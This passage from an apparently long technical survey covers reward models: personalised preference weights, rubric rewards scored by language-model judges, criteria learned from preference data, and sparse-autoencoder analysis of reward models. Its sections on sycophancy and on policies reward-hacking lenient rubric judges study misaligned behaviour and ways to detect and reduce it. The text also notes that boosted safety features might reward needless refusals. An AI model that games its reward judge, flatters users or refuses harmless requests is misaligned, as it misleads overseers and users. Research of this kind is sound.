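where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average error varies from person to person. More comparisons per rater reduce only $V_{\text{within}}/n$. If the two variances are equal, collecting 1,000 comparisons from 100 people instead of 1,000 people makes this bound about 2.3 times as large. A developer should therefore recruit many raters, although one comparison from each is too little to estimate anyone's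 own weights.

The number of comparisons needed from a new person varies widely. The table lists tests from Bose and colleagues and from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined LoRe's approach. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a single reward for everyone.

| Study and data | New people | Comparisons from each | Change in accuracy |
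|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM (most diverse setting) | 1,000 simulated | 9 | +6.9 |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | +2.4 |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | about 4 | +10.0 (affected by a bug) |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 60 | 5 to 50 | −1.2 with 5, rising towards 0 |

The simulated people in PersonalLLM each have a true reward that is a weighted sum of ten reward models, matching LoRe's assumption. PRISM, a set of conversations with participants from 75 countries, should be a harder test, yet LoRe's gain is largest there. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's released code that explains at least part of this. The code stored each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks that the chosen response lacked, so a reward model could distinguish the two by punctuation. With the bug fixed, held-out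 accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the starting reward model. The 98% comes from running the released code, whereas Bose and colleagues' paper reports 71.0%, so the correction doesn't show how much of the published gain was real.

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation, $w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$. They then set every $\delta_u$ to zero to measure what the personal deviations contribute. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The shared average alone was about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model, including for people whose choices were not used to fit it. They found no reliable benefit from personal deviations on PRISM either.

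A null result could also mean that the method is too weak to detect personal preferences. To test this, the researchers created simulated people with opposed tastes. Personal rewards predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a shared reward. When the researchers planted two opposed groups in PRISM's own data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So with this amount of data, the method can find strong differences between people. Weaker differences, or ones that the frozen network's features don't represent, could still exist.

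### Changing priorities, missing objectives and divided groups

The usual update counts an answer from last year as much as one from today. Suppose a person favours helpfulness in 20 questions like the first pair in the worked example, then changes her priorities and favours safety in the next five. The most probable weight on helpfulness is still 0.74. If each new answer reduces the influence of every older one by 20%, the estimate falls to 0.53. But the total influence of all answers can never exceed that of five new ones, so the estimate stays noisy even for someone whose priorities never change. A person may also want brevity at work and detail at home, and her priorities will seem to change constantly unless the weights depend on the prompt.

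Missing objectives are harder to notice. If someone values humour but the reward model scores only helpfulness and safety, the program can still fit weights to her choices. If the funnier responses happen to be less safe, it will give safety a low weight, and a policy trained on those weights will become less safe without becoming funnier. Something similar happened in MORAL's delivery world, where the agent could break vases. The hand-written delivery reward didn't account for the vases, so policies with more weight on delivery broke more of them.

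A developer can test for a missing objective with pairs of responses that score equally on every objective. Whatever the weights, the model predicts that either response is equally likely to be preferred, so a person who consistently prefers the funnier one is using something the model doesn't score. However, a program that chooses questions to maximise information about the weights will never choose these pairs, because their expected information gain is zero. The developer has to reserve some questions for them.

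A single reward can't satisfy everyone in a group whose members disagree. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's choice disappoints 49% of people, and mixing the two in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. Personal rewards can satisfy everyone if each person's preference is stable and the model has learned it. Their analysis also implies that when people agree, the extra flexibility only increases the amount of data needed. Personal weights also don't help when the group must share one response, such as a school's official advice to parents, because someone still has to decide how much each member's priorities count.

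### Personal weights and flattery

Personal weights help people whose needs differ from the majority's. A doctor may want technical terms and a tired parent may want three sentences, but a shared reward would give both the average user's style. However, Williams found that people tended to choose the more sycophantic response, and a program that fits weights to people's choices would learn this preference the same way it learns a preference for short answers.

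Personalisation can teach a reward model to favour flattery that a shared model would not learn to favour. Suppose half of the users want higher taxes, half want lower taxes, and everyone picks answers that support their own view. These choices cancel out in a shared reward model, but a few of them may be enough for a personalised model to infer which side a user is on, and the policy is then rewarded for arguing that side. A shared model can still learn to reward agreement with opinions that users state in the prompt.

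Naming the objectives is a partial defence against flattery, because a developer can let people's choices set the weights on length, tone and detail while keeping the weight on accuracy the same for everyone. This is much harder with unnamed components. In Eldagla and colleagues' model, people's choices don't determine the individual components, so none has a fixed meaning that a developer could check for flattery.

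Another defence is to forbid negative weights. Peschl and colleagues trained MORAL on two experts who both avoided vases, then answered every question in favour of breaking them. The policy broke fewer vases as training went on, because no non-negative mixture of the two experts' rewards favours breaking them. Similarly, if every component of a personal reward model ranks a true answer above a flattering false one, no user's choices can reverse that order. Eldagla and colleagues give up this protection by allowing negative weights, so that one person can dislike what another likes. When their model had only one component, 13 of 1,000 fits gave a person a negative weight, which reversed all the model's rankings for that person.

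## Rewards built from written criteria

ArmoRM learns from ratings what objectives such as "helpfulness" mean. A developer can instead write a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and have a language model, called the judge, check whether a response meets each one. The reward is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k=1$ if the criterion holds for the response and $g_k=0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

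$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen is safe. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for mentioning stomach bleeding, and −4 for advising the user to combine ibuprofen with a similar drug. An answer that states the dose but doesn't mention stomach bleeding scores $(5+0+4)/12=0.75$, where the 4 is credit for avoiding the bad advice. The rubric shows that mentioning stomach bleeding would have raised the score to 1. An empty answer scores 0.33 because it also avoids the bad advice.

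Rubrics often differ from prompt to prompt, whereas ArmoRM scores every response on the same 19 objectives. Mahmoud and colleagues used *RubricHub*, a dataset with rubrics that a program generated from reference answers.

### Weights set by hand and weights fitted to choices

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward from a language model's verdicts on written rules. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights set by hand, according to *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026). Setting weights by hand requires no preference data and makes the developer's priorities visible, but nobody has checked those weights against anyone's choices. As with ArmoRM, the weights alone don't explain why one response beats another.

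The alternative is to fit the weights to people's choices. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factual, readable or too long. A language model answers each question with a score $r_c(x,y)$. They rescaled each score to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fitted one coefficient $\lambda_c$ per question by logistic regression:

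$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c\lambda_c\,\big(r_c(x,y_1)-r_c(x,y_2)\big)\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in the answers to the questions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the largest coefficients on a dataset of conversations were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. A response that is one standard deviation more helpful, and otherwise the same, therefore has $e^{0.246}\approx1.28$ times the odds of winning.

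The reward is stable because it has so few parameters. Go and colleagues fitted two compositional models on separate halves of 20,000 comparisons, used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and checked the scores from the other. The two models' scores stayed close, while those of two ordinary reward models diverged as the number of responses grew. As few as 500 comparisons were enough to make the compositional models consistent. Overoptimisation also began later and was milder when another reward model stood in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

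Go and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and had Claude 2, rather than people, compare the pick with a random response. On the conversations, the compositional model won 74% of the time and an ordinary reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter network won 59%. On questions from an online forum, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. When GPT-3.5 answered the compositional model's questions, the model won 81% of the time on the conversations and 67% on the forum data, so much of its quality depends on the language model that answers those questions.

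The coefficients can be misleading. With the smaller judge, the largest one was +0.420, for a question labelled "fail-to-consider-context". Good answers score high on this question in the examples that Go and colleagues print, so its scale presumably runs in the opposite direction to its name, and the positive coefficient means that people prefer answers that consider the context.

### Recovering criteria from existing choices

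Go and colleagues chose their questions in advance. If labellers cared about something else, the regression could not reveal it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for the criteria in the preference data. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. Their program starts from the judgements and looks for a short list that would reproduce them:

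1. A language model sees one preference pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group.
3. The language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
4. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best few.

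A list of principles is hard to evaluate because a modern language model already agrees with most human choices without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested principles on human judgements from AlpacaEval with every label reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles, and with 66% on new pairs when given principles derived from 65 pairs. With 324 pairs for each part of the test, agreement was 34% without principles and 61% with them. The principles therefore carried information about the labels, but GPT-4o still disagreed with more than a third of them. On the original labels, the principles barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy.

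The search also found preferences that nobody would write into a guideline. In a separate run, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% on PRISM. Choosing a numbered list matched more than 70% on AlpacaEval and PRISM, although it applied to far fewer pairs. They warn that a principle can fit the choices without having caused them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well. For example, labellers may have wanted more detail, and the detailed responses happened to be longer.

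Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, present a related method called Auto-Rubric. A language model writes criteria for one preference pair, and the program checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred response. If it doesn't, the language model revises the criteria and tries again. The program then selects a varied subset from the pool. It represents each criterion as a list of numbers (an embedding), puts these side by side in a matrix $E$, and looks for the set $S$ that maximises

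$$C(S)=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|S|}E^\top E\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant. This quantity grows when the embeddings point in different directions. With $\varepsilon^2=0.5$ and embeddings of length 1, a single criterion gives $\frac12\log3\approx0.55$. Adding an exact duplicate still gives 0.55, while adding an unrelated criterion gives $\frac12\log4\approx0.69$. The program adds criteria one by one until the gain runs out, which happened after 70 preference pairs. About 60 criteria remained, and the language model sorted them under five headings.

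Xie and colleagues emphasise that a judge with these criteria beat a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, and the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same network, scored 78.2%. (ArmoRM scored 66.5%, which would explain its absence from Malik and colleagues' list of leading models.) Most of the judge's accuracy comes from the underlying model rather than the criteria. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores for the same judges with no rubric, with the handwritten Arena-Hard prompt, and with criteria from the two search methods.

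| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard's prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.9 |

The 70 pairs added 6.5 points to the smallest judge's score and almost nothing to the strongest judge's. For Qwen3-32B, the hand-written prompt did slightly better than the learned criteria, although Auto-Rubric had the highest average over four benchmarks for all three judges. For the smallest judge, Inverse Constitutional AI came second on that average, 0.15 points behind.

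Because new pairs soon stopped adding criteria, Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. But their stopping rule only measures whether the language model is still generating criteria with unfamiliar embeddings, and people may well care about things the model never generates.

Xie and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 54.2%, and it rose to 57.0% after a correction for style. Under the same correction, the win rate fell from 55.1% to 50.3% for the policy trained with Skywork's reward model and from 50.8% to 46.4% for the one trained with ArmoRM. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to criteria such as "Clarity" and "Conciseness". They took the figures for the other two policies from an earlier paper, so differences in training could also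 have contributed.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also learns readable descriptions of preference data. Other researchers recover such descriptions from a trained reward model instead of from the data.

### From a constitution to 329 criteria

Gaebler and colleagues start from Claude's constitution, a long document Anthropic published in January 2026 that sets out how its model Claude should behave, rather than from data or a handful of questions. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into criteria, each with a definition, a scale that describes every level, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the judge. One criterion, for example, covers firmness when a user argues cleverly for crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

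They revised the list until each criterion described a single behaviour, with higher scores always meaning more of it. They split the criterion for political balance into two, one for how fully a response argues the liberal side and one for the conservative side. This distinguishes a response that argues both sides well from one that argues neither, and lets a developer change either weight alone. They also made separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft. They dropped the criterion for deliberate underperformance because a judge can't detect it from one response without knowing what the model can do.

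To score sycophancy, the judge needs more than the response, because praise for a poem may be flattery or an honest opinion. The judge rewrites the prompt without the user's stated view, gets a new answer from the same model, and scores how much the model's assessment of the poem changes. To detect discrimination, the judge makes a similar comparison by removing a person's name and pronouns.

The final rubric has 329 criteria, about 60% of them under helpfulness or avoiding harm. Many rarely apply to the prompts in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues kept 89 active. They kept a criterion if its scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no label that is "yes" 10% of the time, or if they needed it for an experiment.

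They ran everything with three base models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one scored candidate responses on the 89 criteria. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the same candidates by choosing the best, removing it, and choosing again. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{r(y_j)}},\qquad r(y)=\beta^\top\phi(y),$$

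where $\phi(y)$ lists the 89 scores and $\beta$ the weights. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best response comes first with probability 0.67 and the next best then beats the last with probability 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. About 800 rankings determined the 89 weights for each base model.

Gaebler and colleagues checked the fitted rewards against five ordinary reward models on prompts where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. The rewards fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the ordinary models about as well as the ordinary models agreed with each other. The reward fitted with GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was generally lower on the other kinds of prompt.

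### Changing the weights and retraining

Gaebler and colleagues changed only a few reward weights to steer behaviour. For each prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest reward under the new weights, then fine-tuned the base model to imitate the picks. The prompts and candidates were the same for every setting, so any difference between two trained policies comes from the weights.

The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 American topics. The modified reward was

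$$r'=r_0+\frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}}-g_{\text{left}}),$$

where $r_0$ is the fitted reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over the candidates, and the two $g$ are the scores for conservative and liberal argument. With $\beta_{\text{lean}}=1$, a response that scores one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument than another gains one standard deviation over it. Raising $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ made all three trained policies more conservative, and the effect carried over to seven topics absent from training, including abortion and guns. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged which Americans would like each answer better. By this measure, Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range that existing open and closed models cover.

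To study helpfulness and harm, the researchers used requests for which the more helpful of two known answers was also less safe. They raised the weights of four criteria, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and left every harm criterion unchanged. The policies became both more helpful and more harmful. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between helpfulness and harm without new labels, but cannot remove the tradeoff by changing these weights. Changing the political weights barely affected harm, but a larger weight on helpfulness made some policies more liberal, most clearly for Gemma when it also had a strong conservative setting. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following remained broadly stable.

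In the sycophancy experiment, the model rated a poem or a mathematical solution out of five after the user said that they liked or disliked it. The gap between the two ratings measures sycophancy. Before any steering, the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, even though the constitution Gemma was given for those rankings explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Williams's fitted weights had shown a similar preference for sycophancy in people's choices.

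Gaebler and colleagues then penalised both sycophancy and its opposite, in which a response moves away from what the user wants to hear in order to seem independent. The gap shrank for all three base models, including on written arguments, which were absent from training. With strong penalties, it fell below the gaps of the existing models they tested. They attribute the remaining gap partly to errors by the judge. If the judge mistakenly gives a flattering response a low sycophancy score, even an infinite penalty won't prevent that response from being selected. They also refitted the weights with a rule that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. This rule made Gemma's error impossible, and the results were similar.

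In the last experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased the labels. The model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. With probability $q$, the researchers reversed each ranking that went against the gender stereotype, so at $q=1$ every label favoured the stereotype. As $q$ rose, policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations, and their film recommendations also became more stereotyped. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, with or without the rule about signs.

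The rubric stayed stable because it has no way to express the bias. It can score whether a model treats men and women differently, but not who benefits, so no weight on that criterion favours female nurses over male nurses. Other criteria could still have carried the preference if they were correlated with it. The comparison is also uneven, because the rubric's weights came from 200 biased comparisons and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, while the ordinary reward models learned only from 400 biased comparisons. Some of the rubric's stability may come from the clean data.

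Above all, these policies had no opportunity to exploit the judge. They imitated responses from fixed pools of two to nine candidates per prompt, many of them written to a specification, such as one piece of feedback for each rating from 1 to 5. A judge's error could at most promote the wrong candidate. With best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues reached the worst overoptimisation only when selecting from far more candidates. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open what happens when a policy writes its own responses during training and the reward reinforces whatever scores well. They also steered only a few of the 89 criteria, and optimisation could move towards behaviour that the rubric doesn't list.

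### Training a policy against a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied this riskier case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. For evaluation only, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference between the two rewards comes from the judge.

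Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. To see what training does to these errors, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Let $N_k=1$ if criterion $k$ is newly met according to the judge and $J_k=1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

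$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k},$$

the share of the policy's new credit that nobody on the panel would grant. Requiring all three to reject makes it a cautious estimate.

| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. By the end, about two thirds of the new credit on medical questions was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's assessment. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge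 scored 0.316 at the last check and was still improving.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of the cases, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

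These results matter for Gaebler and colleagues' design, in which the model being trained is also the judge. GPT-OSS-20B, one of their three base models, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 90% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of the Qwen3 14B that Gaebler and colleagues used, wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria. They gave their judges worked examples for most criteria, which may have helped, but a judge as lenient as Qwen3-30B-A3B would make many errors that a policy could exploit.

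### What a criterion explains when its judge is opaque

Anyone can recompute a rubric reward exactly from the verdicts and weights, but the verdicts come from a language model whose workings nobody can read. The judge may mark "mentions the maximum dose and the risk of bleeding" as met when the response mentions only the dose. Mahmoud and colleagues' cases show that a judge can give credit for something far from what the written criterion requires.

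Go and colleagues illustrate interpretability with an example that shows the same difficulty. One response attributes the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". GPT-3.5 gave it a factuality score of 0.278, on a scale where the average response scores 0. Someone who read only the scores would think this false answer was slightly more factual than average.

A judge's own preferences can also override the criterion. In Findeis and colleagues' test with reversed labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the same principles that GPT-4o had followed with some success.

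Even so, people can check a verdict on a specific criterion, such as whether a response states the maximum dose, more easily than an overall score of 0.75. Mahmoud and colleagues could count and sort the judge's errors only because each verdict was a claim about the response. Narrow criteria are the easiest to check. A verdict on "helpfulness", which had the largest coefficient with GPT-3.5 in Go and colleagues' model, is nearly as hard to check as the overall score. For sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues' comparison with a rewritten prompt is better evidence than asking the judge directly, because it tests whether the user's opinion affected the response. However, the judge still has to decide how large the difference is.

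### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect judge would not have solved the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. They had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

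The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so length bias can't explain the result. No people compared the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for content that should be present and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the rest. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A policy can earn credit by adding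 a relevant fact, and it loses almost nothing if the next sentence is wrong. The evidence is correlational because they didn't train a policy on a rubric with different proportions.

Rubrics give more weight to what an answer should include than to what it should leave out, because the second is harder to list. Someone writing a medical rubric can name the five facts that an answer needs, but not every false or distracting thing it might add. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to errors and unwanted content, more than the automatically generated rubrics did.

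### Remedies

A stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence. GPT-OSS-120B reduced false credit and cut the loss in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. But it costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. Even in the best case, the science run, the trained policy beat its starting model in only 37.6% of comparisons.

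Stopping early helps if one knows when to stop. The training reward gives no warning, because it was at or near its highest value at the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write responses $o$, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,\text{rubric})\big],$$

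with the logarithms averaged per token. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.2. The value approaches zero as the policy comes to write by default what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of it. But the panel's reward uses the same rubric. A signal that follows it can't warn of a decline in qualities that the rubric leaves out.

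*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy is never scored on the same rubric twice. With equal weights and a fixed number of criteria removed, however, the average reward over all subsets equals the reward from the full rubric. A criterion that the judge wrongly marks as met still adds as much reward on average, so any benefit has to come from making that reward less regular. To measure the effect, the method compares the training judge with a stronger one from another model family every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts.

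*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, which could fix omissions that neither a better judge nor dropout can fix. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment for such remedies. They deliberately give the judge a known bias so they can see when a policy starts to exploit it, and they are testing a program that detects this moment from the training logs. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors more weight, adding criteria for specific faults, and updating the rubric as the policy changes, but tested none of these.

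## Looking inside a trained reward model

The judge that applies a rubric is as opaque as an ordinary reward model. Some researchers therefore study the trained network, either by decomposing its internal activations or by comparing the scores it gives to many texts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a reward model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each quality over many numbers and uses each number for many qualities. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will have one meaning.

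Write $\mathbf h$ for the activations and $M$ for the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes the strength of every feature and keeps only the $K$ largest:

$$\mathbf z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf h-\mathbf b)\big).$$

The other $M-K$ strengths become zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the few features that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf h}=\mathbf b+\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i\,\mathbf v_i,$$

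where $\mathbf v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of numbers as long as $\mathbf h$. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $\mathbf b$ and the directions to make the error $\|\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\|_2^2$ small. Other versions have no fixed $K$ and instead add a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$, which pushes most strengths to zero.

For example, suppose the activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. If the encoder uses the same directions and $\mathbf b=0$, the activations $(1.2,1.6)$ give strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $K=1$, only the last feature stays active, and $2.0\times(0.6,0.8)$ rebuilds the activations exactly. The autoencoder therefore describes the activations with one quality, although the two original numbers could be read as two.

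This training doesn't specify which qualities the autoencoder should find. Unlike ArmoRM's 19 objectives, the autoencoder's features are learned without ratings, but someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

### SARM

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder into the reward model itself. They call the result the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model (SARM) and train it in three steps:

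1. The autoencoder learns from the activations in the middle layer of a Llama-3 model as it reads about a billion tokens of web text. It uses only the last token of each sentence, where the activations tend to reflect the whole sentence rather than one word.
2. The researchers discard every layer above the middle one and attach the autoencoder's encoder in their place.
3. They train the remaining layers and a list of weights $w_i$ on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the encoder frozen.

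The reward is a weighted sum of the feature strengths at the last token of the response:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,z_i.$$

In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, $M$ is 65,536 and $K$ is 192, so each score is a sum of at most 192 terms. A developer can list the terms in order of size and see which features raised or lowered the score. The sum is exact, but a feature that had a clear meaning on web text may lose it, because the encoder stays frozen while the layers beneath it change, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss preserves that meaning.

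The table compares SARM with some of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues list for RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8B model | 4.3 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM, from the 3B model | 2.7 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 70 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
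| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |

SARM's score of 73.6 is the highest in the SARM paper's comparison, but it would be near the bottom of Malik and colleagues' list of leading models. The Skywork model is the closest match to SARM, since both are Llama models trained on Skywork's preference data. SARM scores 1.8 points higher with fewer parameters, and about 1.3 of those points come from the Ties category.

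To test whether the autoencoder itself helps, Zhang and colleagues replaced its encoder with a random layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4. An autoencoder trained on every token instead of the last token of each sentence gave 71.5. Neither test includes an ordinary reward model built on the same lower half of the network, so it remains unknown whether reading the reward through features helps or hurts performance. Sparsity seems to lower the score only slightly, since cutting the number of active features from 240 to 48 in a smaller SARM reduced it by less than one point.

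### Changing the weight of a safety feature

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can change its priorities by editing one weight. Zhang and colleagues used a set of safety prompts to find the feature that was most active in preferred responses relative to rejected ones. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for correct responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses, including wrong responses to safety prompts. They plot the two distributions but don't state the size of the shift.

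The formula guarantees part of this result. Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ changes a score by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. If $w_i$ is 0.0008 and $z_i$ is 500, multiplying $w_i$ by 5 adds 1.6 to the score. The experiment therefore tests where the feature is active, which is mostly on good responses to safety prompts. A feature for the stock phrases of a refusal would produce the same result. Raising the weight of such a feature could also reward refusals of harmless requests, and a plot of average scores wouldn't show this.

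### SAFER, SparseRM and SteerRM

A developer has to train SARM as a new reward model. SAFER uses an autoencoder to explain an existing reward model without changing its scores. SparseRM replaces the usual reward model with a small network that uses an ordinary language model's activations. SteerRM corrects an already trained reward model while that model computes a score.

For SAFER, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the activations. If $h_i^+$ is the total strength of feature $i$ over all preferred responses and $h_i^-$ its total over rejected ones, the feature's score is

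$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from ranking high by accident. With $C=400$, totals of 900 and 300 give a score of 0.375, while totals of 9 and 3 give only 0.015. GPT-4o rated how closely each high-ranking feature related to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that it rated 5 out of 5.

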